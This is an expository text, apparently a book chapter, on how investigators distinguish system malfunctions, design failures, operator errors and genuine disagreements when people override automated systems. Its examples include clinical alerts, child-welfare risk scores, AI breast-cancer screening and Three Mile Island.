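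De-Arteaga and colleagues could make this comparison only because somebody had kept the displayed scores. Nobody could reproduce the glitch afterwards, so rerunning the system on the county's records would have produced the right score, with no sign that the worker had seen a different one. The recalculation was also imperfect, because people's roles in a case can change as it develops. A different adult may now be listed as the suspected abuser, for example, so some inputs differed although no query had failed. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected these differences to affect the scores less than the glitch did, but an investigator who wants to reproduce a score exactly needs a copy of the records as they stood when it was first calculated.

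The study covered decisions up to December 2017. It left out reports without a score, reports that the law requires the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation, since the workers had no real choice about those. The remaining 11,802 reports came from before and after the launch.

The workers did respond to the program by changing which reports they screened in. Among reports with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The overall share stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it can.

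Workers often rejected the program's mandatory label, and did so more often when it was wrong. They screened in 66 per cent of all the reports that the program labelled mandatory, but 57 per cent of those where the recalculated score did not justify the label. The 66 per cent includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat higher and the true gap somewhat wider than nine points.

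The difference was larger where the program had underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. When a report deserved the mandatory label, the displayed score made little difference to how likely workers were to screen it in, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Workers were worse at spotting overestimates, except among the highest scores.

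The recalculated score is only a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right. The social workers' findings from their visits are a better check. For displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and for 15 per cent of the others. These figures cover only families that the workers chose to investigate, and nobody knows what they would have found if they had visited the rest.

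De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the workers' access to other evidence. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still had the correct values. They had also learned the job before the program existed. Workers hired later might do worse, but the study could not test that.

This does not show that the workers knew the program was malfunctioning. They saw a score but none of the inputs behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have discovered the glitch if the program had displayed those inputs. A worker could reject a wrong score because the call sounded worse than the number suggested, and would have had the same experience if a working program had missed something. An investigator could tell the two situations apart by recalculating the score, but not from the workers' decisions. Even with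 good evidence available, the workers accepted more than half of the mistaken mandatory labels, so an investigator cannot treat an operator's agreement as a sign that the system was right.

### Independent measurements

An investigator can use replay to find out what a system should have done with its readings, but not whether the readings were accurate. Checking that requires a measurement that does not depend on the same parts. Suppose the pump's log records that 6 ml of the drug has gone into the patient since midnight, but the syringe has emptied by only 2 ml. The pump calculates the dose by counting turns of its motor, but the syringe's marks can be read without relying on the motor. The discrepancy means the dose record is wrong, but it does not show whether the mechanism slipped or somebody seated the syringe badly.

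A second display fed by the same sensor is no check on that sensor, because it will repeat any error. Two separate sensors can also fail for the same reason, such as ice or a workshop that calibrates both wrongly. If they agree, the investigator can rule out only a fault in one of them alone, and if they disagree, the investigator needs other evidence to tell which is right. On the Lion Air flight, the aircraft's normal climb could have provided that evidence.

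An instrument's known errors also matter. A Black Hawk helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, D.C., in January 2025. The Army had not taught its pilots about a known problem with their altimeters, according to *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision, report finds* (Kime, 2026). An operator who has not been told of such a problem may have no reason to suspect the instrument, and an investigator who doesn't know of it will reconstruct the wrong height from the same readings.

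### The same pattern elsewhere

A bug in a program is present in every copy of that version, so a search of other hospitals, aircraft or offices that use it may find it again. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, from a variety of health-care organisations, of alerts that mishandled the route by which a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that wrongly included some by which the drug does not reach the whole body. In a similar case at Partners HealthCare, an alert called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, even when they were using it only as eye drops. A hospital that finds one such alert has good reason to check all the others that use the same list.

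Finding no such fault in other pumps is weaker evidence. If 300 other pumps have each had a comparable blockage and all sounded the alarm, the investigator can be about 95 per cent confident that the fault affects fewer than one such blockage in a hundred. That is reassuring about the model in general, but this pump may have a damaged part that the others lack. The figure also holds only if somebody would have noticed a silent pump, and people rarely report an alarm that did not sound.

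Adam Wright, who also worked on the Boston study, had earlier led a team that classified 68 alert malfunctions from American health-care institutions. Their taxonomy sorts each one by its cause, when it began, how it changed the alert's firing and how people discovered it. As Aaron and colleagues recount, the most common route to discovery was a user who told the help desk, filed a safety report or contacted the people maintaining the alerts. Five of the 68 came to light through the comments that clinicians typed when they overrode an alert. Testing before release evidently lets a good deal through. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an article on legal responses to flawed medical software, quotes Wright's 2016 conclusion that existing checks are "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users". (CDSS stands for clinical decision support systems, the family of programs to which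 these alerts belong.)

The date a malfunction began is especially useful to an investigator. If an alert started to misfire on the day of a software upgrade, the upgrade is an obvious possible cause. But the date alone does not establish the cause, because something else in the hospital may have changed at the same time.

### What a run of overrides can prove

Suppose clinicians normally override a certain alert 75 per cent of the time, and would override it 99 per cent of the time if it were broken. They have just overridden it twenty times in a row. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable that run is if the alert is broken than if it is working:

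chance of twenty overrides if broken = 0.99^20 ≈ 0.818

chance of twenty overrides if working = 0.75^20 ≈ 0.00317

likelihood ratio = 0.818 / 0.00317 ≈ 258

If one alert in a hundred is broken, the odds that this one was broken were 1 to 99 before the run. Multiplying them by 258 gives about 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 72 per cent. With nineteen overrides and one acceptance, the probability is only about 7 per cent, because clinicians would accept a broken alert just 1 per cent of the time.

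The calculation treats the twenty overrides as separate judgements, but often they are not. A nurse who has decided that an alert is useless will dismiss it again without rereading it, and a colleague who hears about it may do the same. If later overrides simply repeat an earlier decision, the calculation should count only the original decision.

| How the twenty overrides came about | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the alert is broken |
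|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate decisions | 258 | 72% |
| Ten decisions, each made once and repeated once | 16 | 14% |
| Five decisions, each applied four times | 4 | 4% |
| One decision, applied twenty times | 1.3 | 1.3% |

An average can hide this kind of dependence. Suppose half the nurses on a ward override the alert every time and the other half override it every second time, so that the average is still 75 per cent. If all twenty overrides came from one nurse, the most likely explanation is that this nurse belongs to the first half, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.6. It returns to 258 if the overrides came from twenty nurses chosen at random. An investigator should therefore count the nurses as well as the overrides, and find out whether the nurses had talked to each other.

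The starting figure of 1 per cent is also debatable. At Partners HealthCare, 62 of the 282 rules that fired during the study (22 per cent) turned out to be broken. Starting from 22 per cent, the same twenty separate decisions would bring the probability to nearly 99 per cent.

A third weakness is that the calculation allows only two explanations. The alert may work as before but have become useless because something on the ward has changed. Suppose this explanation has a starting probability of 2 per cent and would also lead clinicians to override the alert 99 per cent of the time. After twenty separate overrides, the probability that the ward has changed is 59 per cent, and the probability that the alert is broken is 30 per cent. More overrides would not separate the two explanations, since both predict the same override rate.

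*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 review of about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had steady trends, and the other three had risen sharply. Staff overrode about 95 per cent of the alerts in both groups, compared with 75 per cent for the other alerts.

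One of the three warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Staff began overriding it much more often in April 2023, mostly at one site. A technical group checked its triggers and found no error in the logic and no change to the live version. A second group interviewed people at the site and learned that the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time, and now required staff to wear masks only around high-risk patients, such as those with weak immune systems.

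The policy change fits the date, but it was probably not the whole explanation. The designers had meant the alert for infection-control administrators, and it now also interrupted bedside nurses. Nurses at the site considered the matter outside their job, many of them were new, and their patients were more complicated than elsewhere. The interviews could not show how much each factor contributed. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended redesigning the alert to run silently and only for the infection-control administrators.

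They call the alert a malfunction because they define the word as any undesired output. Judged against its specification, the alert was a design failure, because the code had no bug and kept following a rule that no longer suited the people receiving it.

Even an override rate of 99 per cent does not prove that an alert has a bug. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic overrode one alert at that rate. It asked them to verify a patient's home medicines, and it fired more than 300,000 times in six months. The clinic's experts blamed its design, because it interrupted doctors who had opened the medicine list before the pharmacists had finished with it.

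### Earlier complaints

The comments clinicians write when they override an alert can be more informative than how often they override it. Aaron and colleagues studied all 120 alert rules at Partners HealthCare that had at least ten override comments between May 2015 and March 2017. These rules had 36,369 comments in total. For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 randomly chosen comments and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

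The reviewer called a rule "broken" if it had fired at least once against its stated logic, which amounts to a malfunction. A rule was "not broken, but could be improved" if it had followed its logic but the logic left out something important in the patient's chart, which is a design failure. The reviewer called the rest "not broken". A second reviewer then went over the findings, and the two settled any differences by discussion.

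Aaron and colleagues found 62 broken rules, 13 that could be improved and 45 with neither problem. The first two groups made up 62.5 per cent of the rules reviewed and about 27 per cent of all the rules that had fired. They treat this as a minimum because they did not investigate rules with few comments. However, a single misfire was enough for a rule to count as "broken", so the figure does not measure how often the rules went wrong. The second reviewer also saw the first one's conclusions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two blind reviewers would have been.

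One of the broken rules was meant to warn about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a spoiled blood sample. One clinician had written, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". After the repair, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Comments on the carvedilol rule included "He is on beta blocker!", which is more useful to an investigator than another comment, "you are stupid".

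Few organisations can check every rule this way, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways to decide which to examine first. For this test, they counted both the broken and the improvable rules as malfunctions. One method ranked rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment. Another ranked them by the share of comments containing "cranky" words or punctuation from a list they had compiled. The third used a naïve Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that learned from hand-labelled comments which words suggested a problem worth investigating.

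| Ranking method | Malfunctions in the top 20 rules | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of comments | 8 | 0.487 |
| Cranky words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naïve Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule above a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A random order would have put about 12 malfunctions in the top 20. Counting comments did worse than that, while searching for cranky words did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work. The hospital group didn't use either method to choose which comments to skip. Since the comments averaged only 25 characters, it decided that staff could read all of them every day, with the cranky ones highlighted.

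This depends on clinicians writing something meaningful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals typed a free-text reason for fewer than 0.5 per cent of the medication alerts they overrode, and that 68 per cent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". A missing or meaningless comment may mean only that the staff were in a hurry.

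Angry comments do not always point to a fault either. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 98 comments, doctors disagreed with the recommendation, explained that the patient could not tolerate the drug, complained about the interruption, or left the matter to another physician. A doctor may genuinely disagree with a sound recommendation, or may have information that the alert lacks, such as a patient's bad reaction to a drug.

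A complaint made before an accident is valuable because the person making it did not yet know the outcome. On the evening of 17 September 2025, an Army Black Hawk on a training flight in Washington State struck power lines and crashed, killing all four soldiers aboard. Five days later, Hill (2025) reported in *USASOC identifies Soldiers who perished in aviation mishap* that the cause was still under investigation. KIRO 7's *Failing autopilot and time pressure* (2026) later reported from investigation documents that a pilot had complained about the same helicopter's autopilot at some point before the crash. The pilot described "several concerning system malfunctions" and said that the autopilot had flown lower than the pilots wanted.

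An earlier complaint that the autopilot flew low is an obvious lead when a helicopter has hit power lines, but it does not establish that the autopilot caused the crash. The date of the complaint is unclear, so mechanics might have repaired the fault before the crash. The crew might also have flown low by choice because they were in a hurry. The documents describe time pressure, including a recommendation to set one training mission deliberately behind schedule so that the crew could discuss how to make up time. To connect the complaint to the crash, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had found and repaired the fault, whether the autopilot was controlling the height when the helicopter reached the lines, and what height the crew had selected. If the crew had selected a safe height and the helicopter was well below it with the autopilot engaged, the complaint would be strong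 supporting evidence. If they were flying by hand, it would explain very little.

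## Testing whether the disagreement was genuine

When an examination finds nothing wrong with the system, every other explanation becomes more probable, not only operator error. Suppose investigators start with a 30 per cent chance of malfunction, 20 per cent of design failure, 10 per cent of coordination breakdown, 20 per cent of operator error and 20 per cent of genuine disagreement, and treat these for simplicity as exclusive. If tests then rule out a malfunction completely, operator error and genuine disagreement each rise from 20 to about 29 per cent. To tell those two apart, the investigators need evidence about whether the operator's position was competent.

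Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, distinguish a mistake, a malfunction and a disagreement using the example of a doctor who consults a diagnostic program for a second opinion on breast cancer. In the first case, the doctor miscopies a patient's treatment history, which the program has right. In the second, the program misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient with no complaints. In the third, the doctor finds no cancer and the program finds an early one, but the doctor can see how the program might have reached that result and is too unsure to dismiss it. An investigator can settle a mistake or a malfunction by siding with whichever party made no error, but that does not help with the third case.

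They also count a conflict as a disagreement when both sides are wrong, but whether that is right depends on why each side was wrong. If the doctor diagnoses a cyst, the program outputs "inflammation" and the patient has a tumour, both conclusions may still have been sound given a poor image. But if the doctor was looking at the wrong patient's scan and the program had received a corrupted file, the case combines an operator error with a malfunction.

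### Where genuine disagreements come from

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) work through an invented case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A 75-year-old with a history of kidney disease and stomach or bowel bleeding arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. A well-tested program called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced Dr Parker would give no drug and watch the patient closely. Untreated lung clots can be fatal, but small ones may not need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

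The conflict may arise because the program lacks information that the doctor has. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard the patient's worries about blood thinners after earlier bad experiences. If missing information is the source, the conflict disappears when both sides have the same facts. If the program can accept the missing information, an investigator can add it in a replay. Otherwise, the investigator can ask other doctors to judge the case without that information and see whether they make the same recommendation as the program.

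*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study known as GEMINI, describes a case in which a program flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra look. Human readers dismissed over half of them after checking the women's earlier mammograms, which the program had not taken into account. The earlier images matter because a shadow that has looked the same for years is less worrying than a new one.

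Missing information can also point to a design failure. If the fact was in the patient's electronic record and the makers could easily have used it, the specification was probably wrong. If it came from a remark at the bedside, nobody could reasonably have expected the program to have it. Earlier mammograms fall in between, since the screening centre had them on file.

The two sides may also weigh the possible outcomes differently. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against a bleed. If the two give similar probabilities but recommend different actions, that is a sign of this kind of disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues argue that such conflicts are inevitable if there is no objective baseline for how much risk is acceptable. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a doctor overrode a blood-pressure alert because the patient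 was elderly and had a reading below 160. The doctor was probably applying a different baseline from the alert's limit of 140.

If the evidence is ambiguous, competent people will disagree even when they have the same information and priorities. The sign of this is that their independent judgements vary widely, and often some of them change their minds on a second reading. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), fourteen radiologists examined 26 cancers that either a program or the human readers had missed. They often described the cancers as having low visibility or indistinct margins. But the median size of the cancers was 9 mm for those the program missed and 21 mm for those people missed. Ambiguity alone would not explain that difference, so the program and the people probably also have different weaknesses, although 26 cases is a small sample.

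Finally, the person and the system may be answering different questions, in which case both answers can be correct. The child-welfare program in Allegheny County predicted whether the authorities would later remove a child from home, while the call workers had to decide whether somebody should visit now. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compared a program's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546. In 206 of those, the discrepancies concerned only nodules that needed no action or details that did not determine the patient's risk category. If a program lists every nodule and a radiologist reports only the ones that matter, such discrepancies may not be disagreements.

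### The same risk, two decisions

Different weights can produce a conflict even when the two sides agree on every fact. Suppose a program and a clinician both put the chance that a patient has a dangerous clot at 8 per cent. The program's threshold for treatment is 5 per cent and the clinician's is 10 per cent, so the program recommends treatment and the clinician declines.

Both thresholds follow from a comparison of two kinds of harm. Let *p* be the probability of a clot, *M* the harm of missing one and *F* the harm of a false alarm, which here means treating somebody who has no clot. Leaving the patient untreated costs *p* × *M* on average, and treating costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Treatment is the better choice when

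*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Moving the terms with *p* to the left gives *p* × (*M* + *F*) > *F*, and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*) = 1 / (1 + *M*/*F*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/10, or 10 per cent.

Of 100 such patients, 8 have a clot and 92 do not. The table counts harm in units of one false alarm.

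| Harm of a miss | Treat all 100 | Treat none | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 false alarms | 92 | 8 × 19 = 152 | Treat |
| 9 false alarms | 92 | 8 × 9 = 72 | Do not treat |

The choice changes at a ratio of 92/8, or 11.5. Neither side has made a factual or arithmetic error. A clot in this patient would not prove the clinician wrong, because the clinician expected 8 in every 100 such patients to have one.

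An investigator can check whether different weights explain a conflict. Thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent produce conflicts only when the risk falls between them, so they can't explain why the clinician left a patient with a 30 per cent risk untreated. That decision would make sense only if a miss were less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The explanation would also be weaker if the same clinician had treated a similar patient with a 6 per cent risk the week before.

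An apparent difference in values may be a difference about facts. The formula assumes that treatment prevents all the harm of a clot. Suppose the clinician accepts that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm but believes that treatment prevents only half of that harm. The benefit of treating a clot is then worth 9.5 false alarms, and the threshold rises to 1/10.5, or about 9.5 per cent. This clinician would also decline at 8 per cent, but because of a belief about the drug that a clinical trial could prove wrong. The investigator should therefore ask separately how bad each outcome is and how well the treatment works.

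Changing a program's threshold can create or remove hundreds of conflicts without changing how well it reads images. The GEMINI study ran its program at a sensitive setting and simulated a stricter one. The stricter setting would have reduced the extra reviews from 1,345 to 896 and the recalls from 55 to 45, but it would have flagged only 10 of the 11 additional cancers. Reasonable people could disagree about whether finding one more cancer justifies the sensitive setting's 449 more reviews and nine more needless recalls.

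Researchers' choices can inflate the number of conflicts too. In *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution* (2026), radiologists put 257 of 2,390 Mexican women in a high-risk group and a program put 840 in it, so at least 583 women had conflicting results. But the program had sorted the women into low, medium and high risk, and the researchers counted "medium" as high. Counting it as low might have removed some of the conflicts.

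### Can a system disagree at all?

Some philosophers doubt that "disagreement" is the right word for any of this. A diagnostic program detects patterns without knowing what they represent, and nobody disagrees with a parrot. Kempt and colleagues raise this objection themselves and partly accept it. If a conflict comes from a program's arbitrary misreading of an image, they prefer to call it a malfunction, because otherwise the doctor has to justify rejecting nonsense. (Their use of the word is broader than an engineer's, since it could include the X-ray model's permitted misses.)

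They do not think this covers every case, since some programs do much of the cognitive work of a diagnosis. In their view, a disagreement with such a program is meaningful when both positions are reasonable and the doctor can understand how the program produced its result, at least well enough to see it as an assessment of the evidence. The doctor may still reject the result, and has what they call a "prerogative to be wrong", but must give reasons. That duty comes from the doctor's responsibility for the patient, not from any authority the program has.

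Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, set a stricter standard. Two doctors who disagree are peers, so each should give the other's opinion equal weight and become less confident. They can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence. A program cannot do this. Tools that highlight which features affected its output do not solve the problem, because the doctor has to interpret the highlights and brings assumptions to that interpretation. Kempt and Nagel compare the program to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They would not allow the doctor simply to adopt that colleague's view, and they propose sending conflicts with a program to a second physician. If the program agrees with the doctor, they require nothing further.

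Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to that last step. A doctor and a program can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, so agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. If every conflict requires a second physician, every agreement does too, and the program saves no time. Data from 2026 support their worry about agreement. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 women who had already had cancer in one breast and developed it in the other. The program and the radiologists agreed on 350 of the women's mammograms, but both missed the cancer in 145 of those. Since all the women had cancer, these figures exaggerate how often agreement is wrong in ordinary screening, but they show that agreement is weak protection against a tumour that is hard to see.

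Pozzi and colleagues add that consulting a second physician takes time, which a patient with a lung clot may not have, and that the physician might recommend yet another treatment. They also reject the idea that either the doctor's or the program's judgment has to prevail. After seeing PE-TER's recommendation, Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither defers to the program nor ignores it. This fairly describes how good doctors use advice, but a compromise is not necessarily safer. A short course could expose the patient to bleeding without preventing much harm from the clot.

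The argument about exchanging reasons may also soon be outdated. Matthews and colleagues expect AI systems to become better at explaining their reasoning and defending their positions, which would remove part of the contrast with a human colleague. But Pozzi and colleagues point out that an explanation can also give a doctor a false sense of justification.

An investigator does not have to decide whether machines have beliefs, because the definition of a genuine disagreement does not depend on it. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma deny that AI systems can have knowledge or moral agency, but still recommend treating a conflict as a sign of uncertainty rather than error. The question matters more for what an investigator can expect of the operator. A doctor who saw only a risk score had little to argue against, so it would be unfair to demand a detailed rebuttal.

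### Blind adjudication

The best available test of competence is blind adjudication, in which competent reviewers judge a case without knowing which position was the machine's or how the case ended. Someone outside the panel prepares a file of the evidence available at the time and presents the two positions as A and B in random order. Each reviewer works alone and records a probability, a decision and whether a competent colleague could have taken each position. The reviewers compare answers only after everyone has finished.

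Both positions should be rewritten in the same form before the reviewers see them, because a risk of "8.3%" obviously comes from a program and "probably not a clot" from a person. The file should also include some cases without a conflict, or the reviewers will assume that somebody made a mistake in every case. If the operator had information that the system lacked, the reviewers should judge the case twice, first without that information and then with it.

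| Pattern in the reviewers' answers | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| They favour the system's position at first and the operator's after receiving the extra information. | The system lacked information. |
| They give similar probabilities but choose different actions. | The two sides weighed the outcomes differently. |
| Their probabilities vary widely. | The evidence was ambiguous. |
| They accept both positions as correct for different purposes. | The two sides were answering different questions. |
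| Nearly all of them reject the operator's position, even with the extra information. | Operator error is likely, if the operator had enough time and adequate tools. |
| Nearly all of them reject the system's position. | The system was wrong, and its specification will show whether the error was a malfunction, a design failure or one of its expected misses. |

A small panel can easily miss a genuine disagreement. Suppose four out of five competent doctors would have treated the patient and one would not. Three randomly chosen reviewers will be unanimous about 52 per cent of the time, and the minority position will then usually look like an error. Ten reviewers will be unanimous only about 11 per cent of the time.

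Blinding matters because reviewers may favour their own profession. In the lung-nodule study, a specialist radiologist reviewed the 546 discrepant scans and agreed with the original radiologist's report in all but two. The program may have been wrong that often, but a reviewer who knew which reading was a colleague's could have produced the same result out of loyalty.

### How often overrides turn out to be appropriate

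The largest body of such reviews concerns prescription alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46 to 96 per cent of alerts. Reviewers judged 29 to 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
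| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3–57% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |

(The range for kidney function should probably start lower, since Poly and colleagues also list a study in which reviewers approved only 12 per cent of such overrides.)

These figures are a strong argument against treating every override as an error, but they do not show how many overrides were genuine disagreements, because overriding a broken alert is also appropriate. Five of the studies looked at harm from drugs, and Poly and colleagues list an increase in harm after inappropriate overrides in all five.

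The reviewers in these studies agreed with each other remarkably well. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is no more than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each reviewer calls 90 out of 100 overrides appropriate, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent by choosing at random at that rate. If they agree on 96 per cent, kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78. Poly and colleagues found kappas between 0.79 and 0.97.

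High values like these show that reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria may still be wrong. In each study, a group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses revised the criteria until everyone accepted them. Reviewers at two hospitals could both reach a kappa of 0.9 and still give opposite verdicts on the same override. This may partly explain why the results for drug interactions vary so widely, although the hospitals also had different patients and alerts.

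The timing of the kappa calculation also matters, because kappa measures independent agreement only if it is calculated before disagreements are resolved. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, checked a language model's labels for 60 records against expert review and reports a kappa of 0.917 before disagreements were resolved and 0.967 afterwards.

### Conflicts in breast screening

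Breast screening provides some of the best recent evidence, because many programmes already have two people read each mammogram and have a procedure for settling their conflicts. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) studied a Swedish trial in which a program joined two radiologists as a third reader. Of 54,991 women, 5,480 had their mammograms sent to a consensus discussion, where radiologists recalled 1,348 for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* breaks down the results by which readers had flagged the mammogram.

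| Flagged by | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The program | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the program | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and the program | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the program flagged, the panel recalled 46 women, about 10 of whom had cancer. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, it recalled 142, about 5 of whom had cancer. The panel seems to have been too sceptical of the program, but these figures don't prove it. The panel may have picked out the 46 women with the clearest signs and correctly dismissed the other 954. If 1 per cent of those 954 had cancer, the panel missed about as many cancers as it found, but if none did, its scepticism was justified. The researchers plan to count the cancers that are diagnosed later.

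When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the program did not, 2.5 per cent of the recalled women had cancer, compared with 25 per cent when one radiologist and the program flagged it. Two people with similar training may make similar mistakes, so a second person's agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

In March 2026, British researchers and Google published a study of 50,000 women from two NHS screening centres. According to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, 22 readers settled 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The final results with a program as the second reader were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5 per cent. But Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that conflicts between the program and a person needed a third expert more often than conflicts between two people.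 This may be partly because a human second reader in Britain sometimes knows the first reader's decision and can go along with it. More frequent conflicts do not necessarily make the results less accurate.

### How adjudication goes wrong

Hindsight is the most familiar problem. If the clinician in the threshold example leaves 100 patients untreated, each with an 8 per cent chance of a clot, about eight of them will have one. A hospital that reviews only bad outcomes will see those cases, which all look like mistakes, but not the other patients, who avoided an unnecessary drug.

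Knowing the outcome can also change how reviewers read the evidence. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancer was found between two screenings. Radiologists reviewing the images found visible signs of cancer in 37, or 31 per cent, which Subelack and colleagues call only "potentially missed". A radiologist who knows that a cancer followed will search harder, and may notice something that few competent readers would have acted on at the time. An investigator could reduce this bias by mixing in mammograms of healthy women and subtracting the rate at which reviewers "find" signs of cancer in them.

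Removing the outcome does not help if the panel and the system share mistaken beliefs. Pozzi and colleagues discuss an argument that doctors may reasonably defer to a program because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But those experts would make a poor panel. Suppose the radiologists at one hospital have always classified one kind of blurred shadow as harmless, and a program learned from thousands of images that they labelled. A visiting radiologist flags such a shadow, the program does not, and a panel of three local radiologists unanimously supports the program. The program's opinion and the panel's three all come from the same source, so they are not four independent opinions. Reviewers who trained elsewhere would be more independent, and a biopsy would be better still.

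Often there is no biopsy, because the decision under review determined whether the patient had one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) counted a case as negative if further tests found no cancer or if nobody recommended any. So if the panel dismissed a mammogram that only the program had flagged, that dismissal made the case count as a false alarm. The panel could also see the program's results during its discussion, so its verdict was not blind.

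Following patients for several years will reveal some of the missing outcomes. A screening programme could also recall a random sample of the women whose flags the panel dismissed, though this would cause worry and extra tests for women, most of whom are healthy. If it recalled 200 women and found two cancers, the best estimate would be that 1 per cent of the dismissed flags were cancers, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1 and 3.6 per cent.

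After a treatment decision, follow-up cannot show what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice. If Dr Parker's patient recovers without blood thinners, nobody will know whether the full dose would have caused a bleed.

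## What it costs to treat every conflict as operator error

Replays, blind panels and follow-up all take time. An organisation can avoid them by assuming that the person erred whenever a conflict with a system ends badly. Few organisations write this down as a rule. More often they apply it by accepting a manufacturer's "no fault found", or by expecting the operator to prove that the system was wrong.

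Assuming that every conflict is operator error is unfair to people who had little control over what happened, and it leaves faults unrepaired. It may also discourage operators from overriding the system when they should, and operators who never override it are no longer an independent check on it. The unfairness and the unrepaired faults are well documented, but there is much less evidence that blame changes how operators behave.

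### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that operators of automated systems often absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure in a similar way, even though they had limited control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that removes heat from the reactor's cooling circuit. The plant shut itself down and started its backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained out. The backup pumps could not deliver water because somebody had left valves shut after a test two days earlier.

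No instrument directly showed the operators how much cooling water was in the reactor. They inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators and maintenance workers made mistakes. But managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners. The designers had left out the reading that the operators most needed.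 The headline writers had not asked what competent peers would have done with the same misleading instruments, and whether switching off the pumps was operator error depends on the answer.

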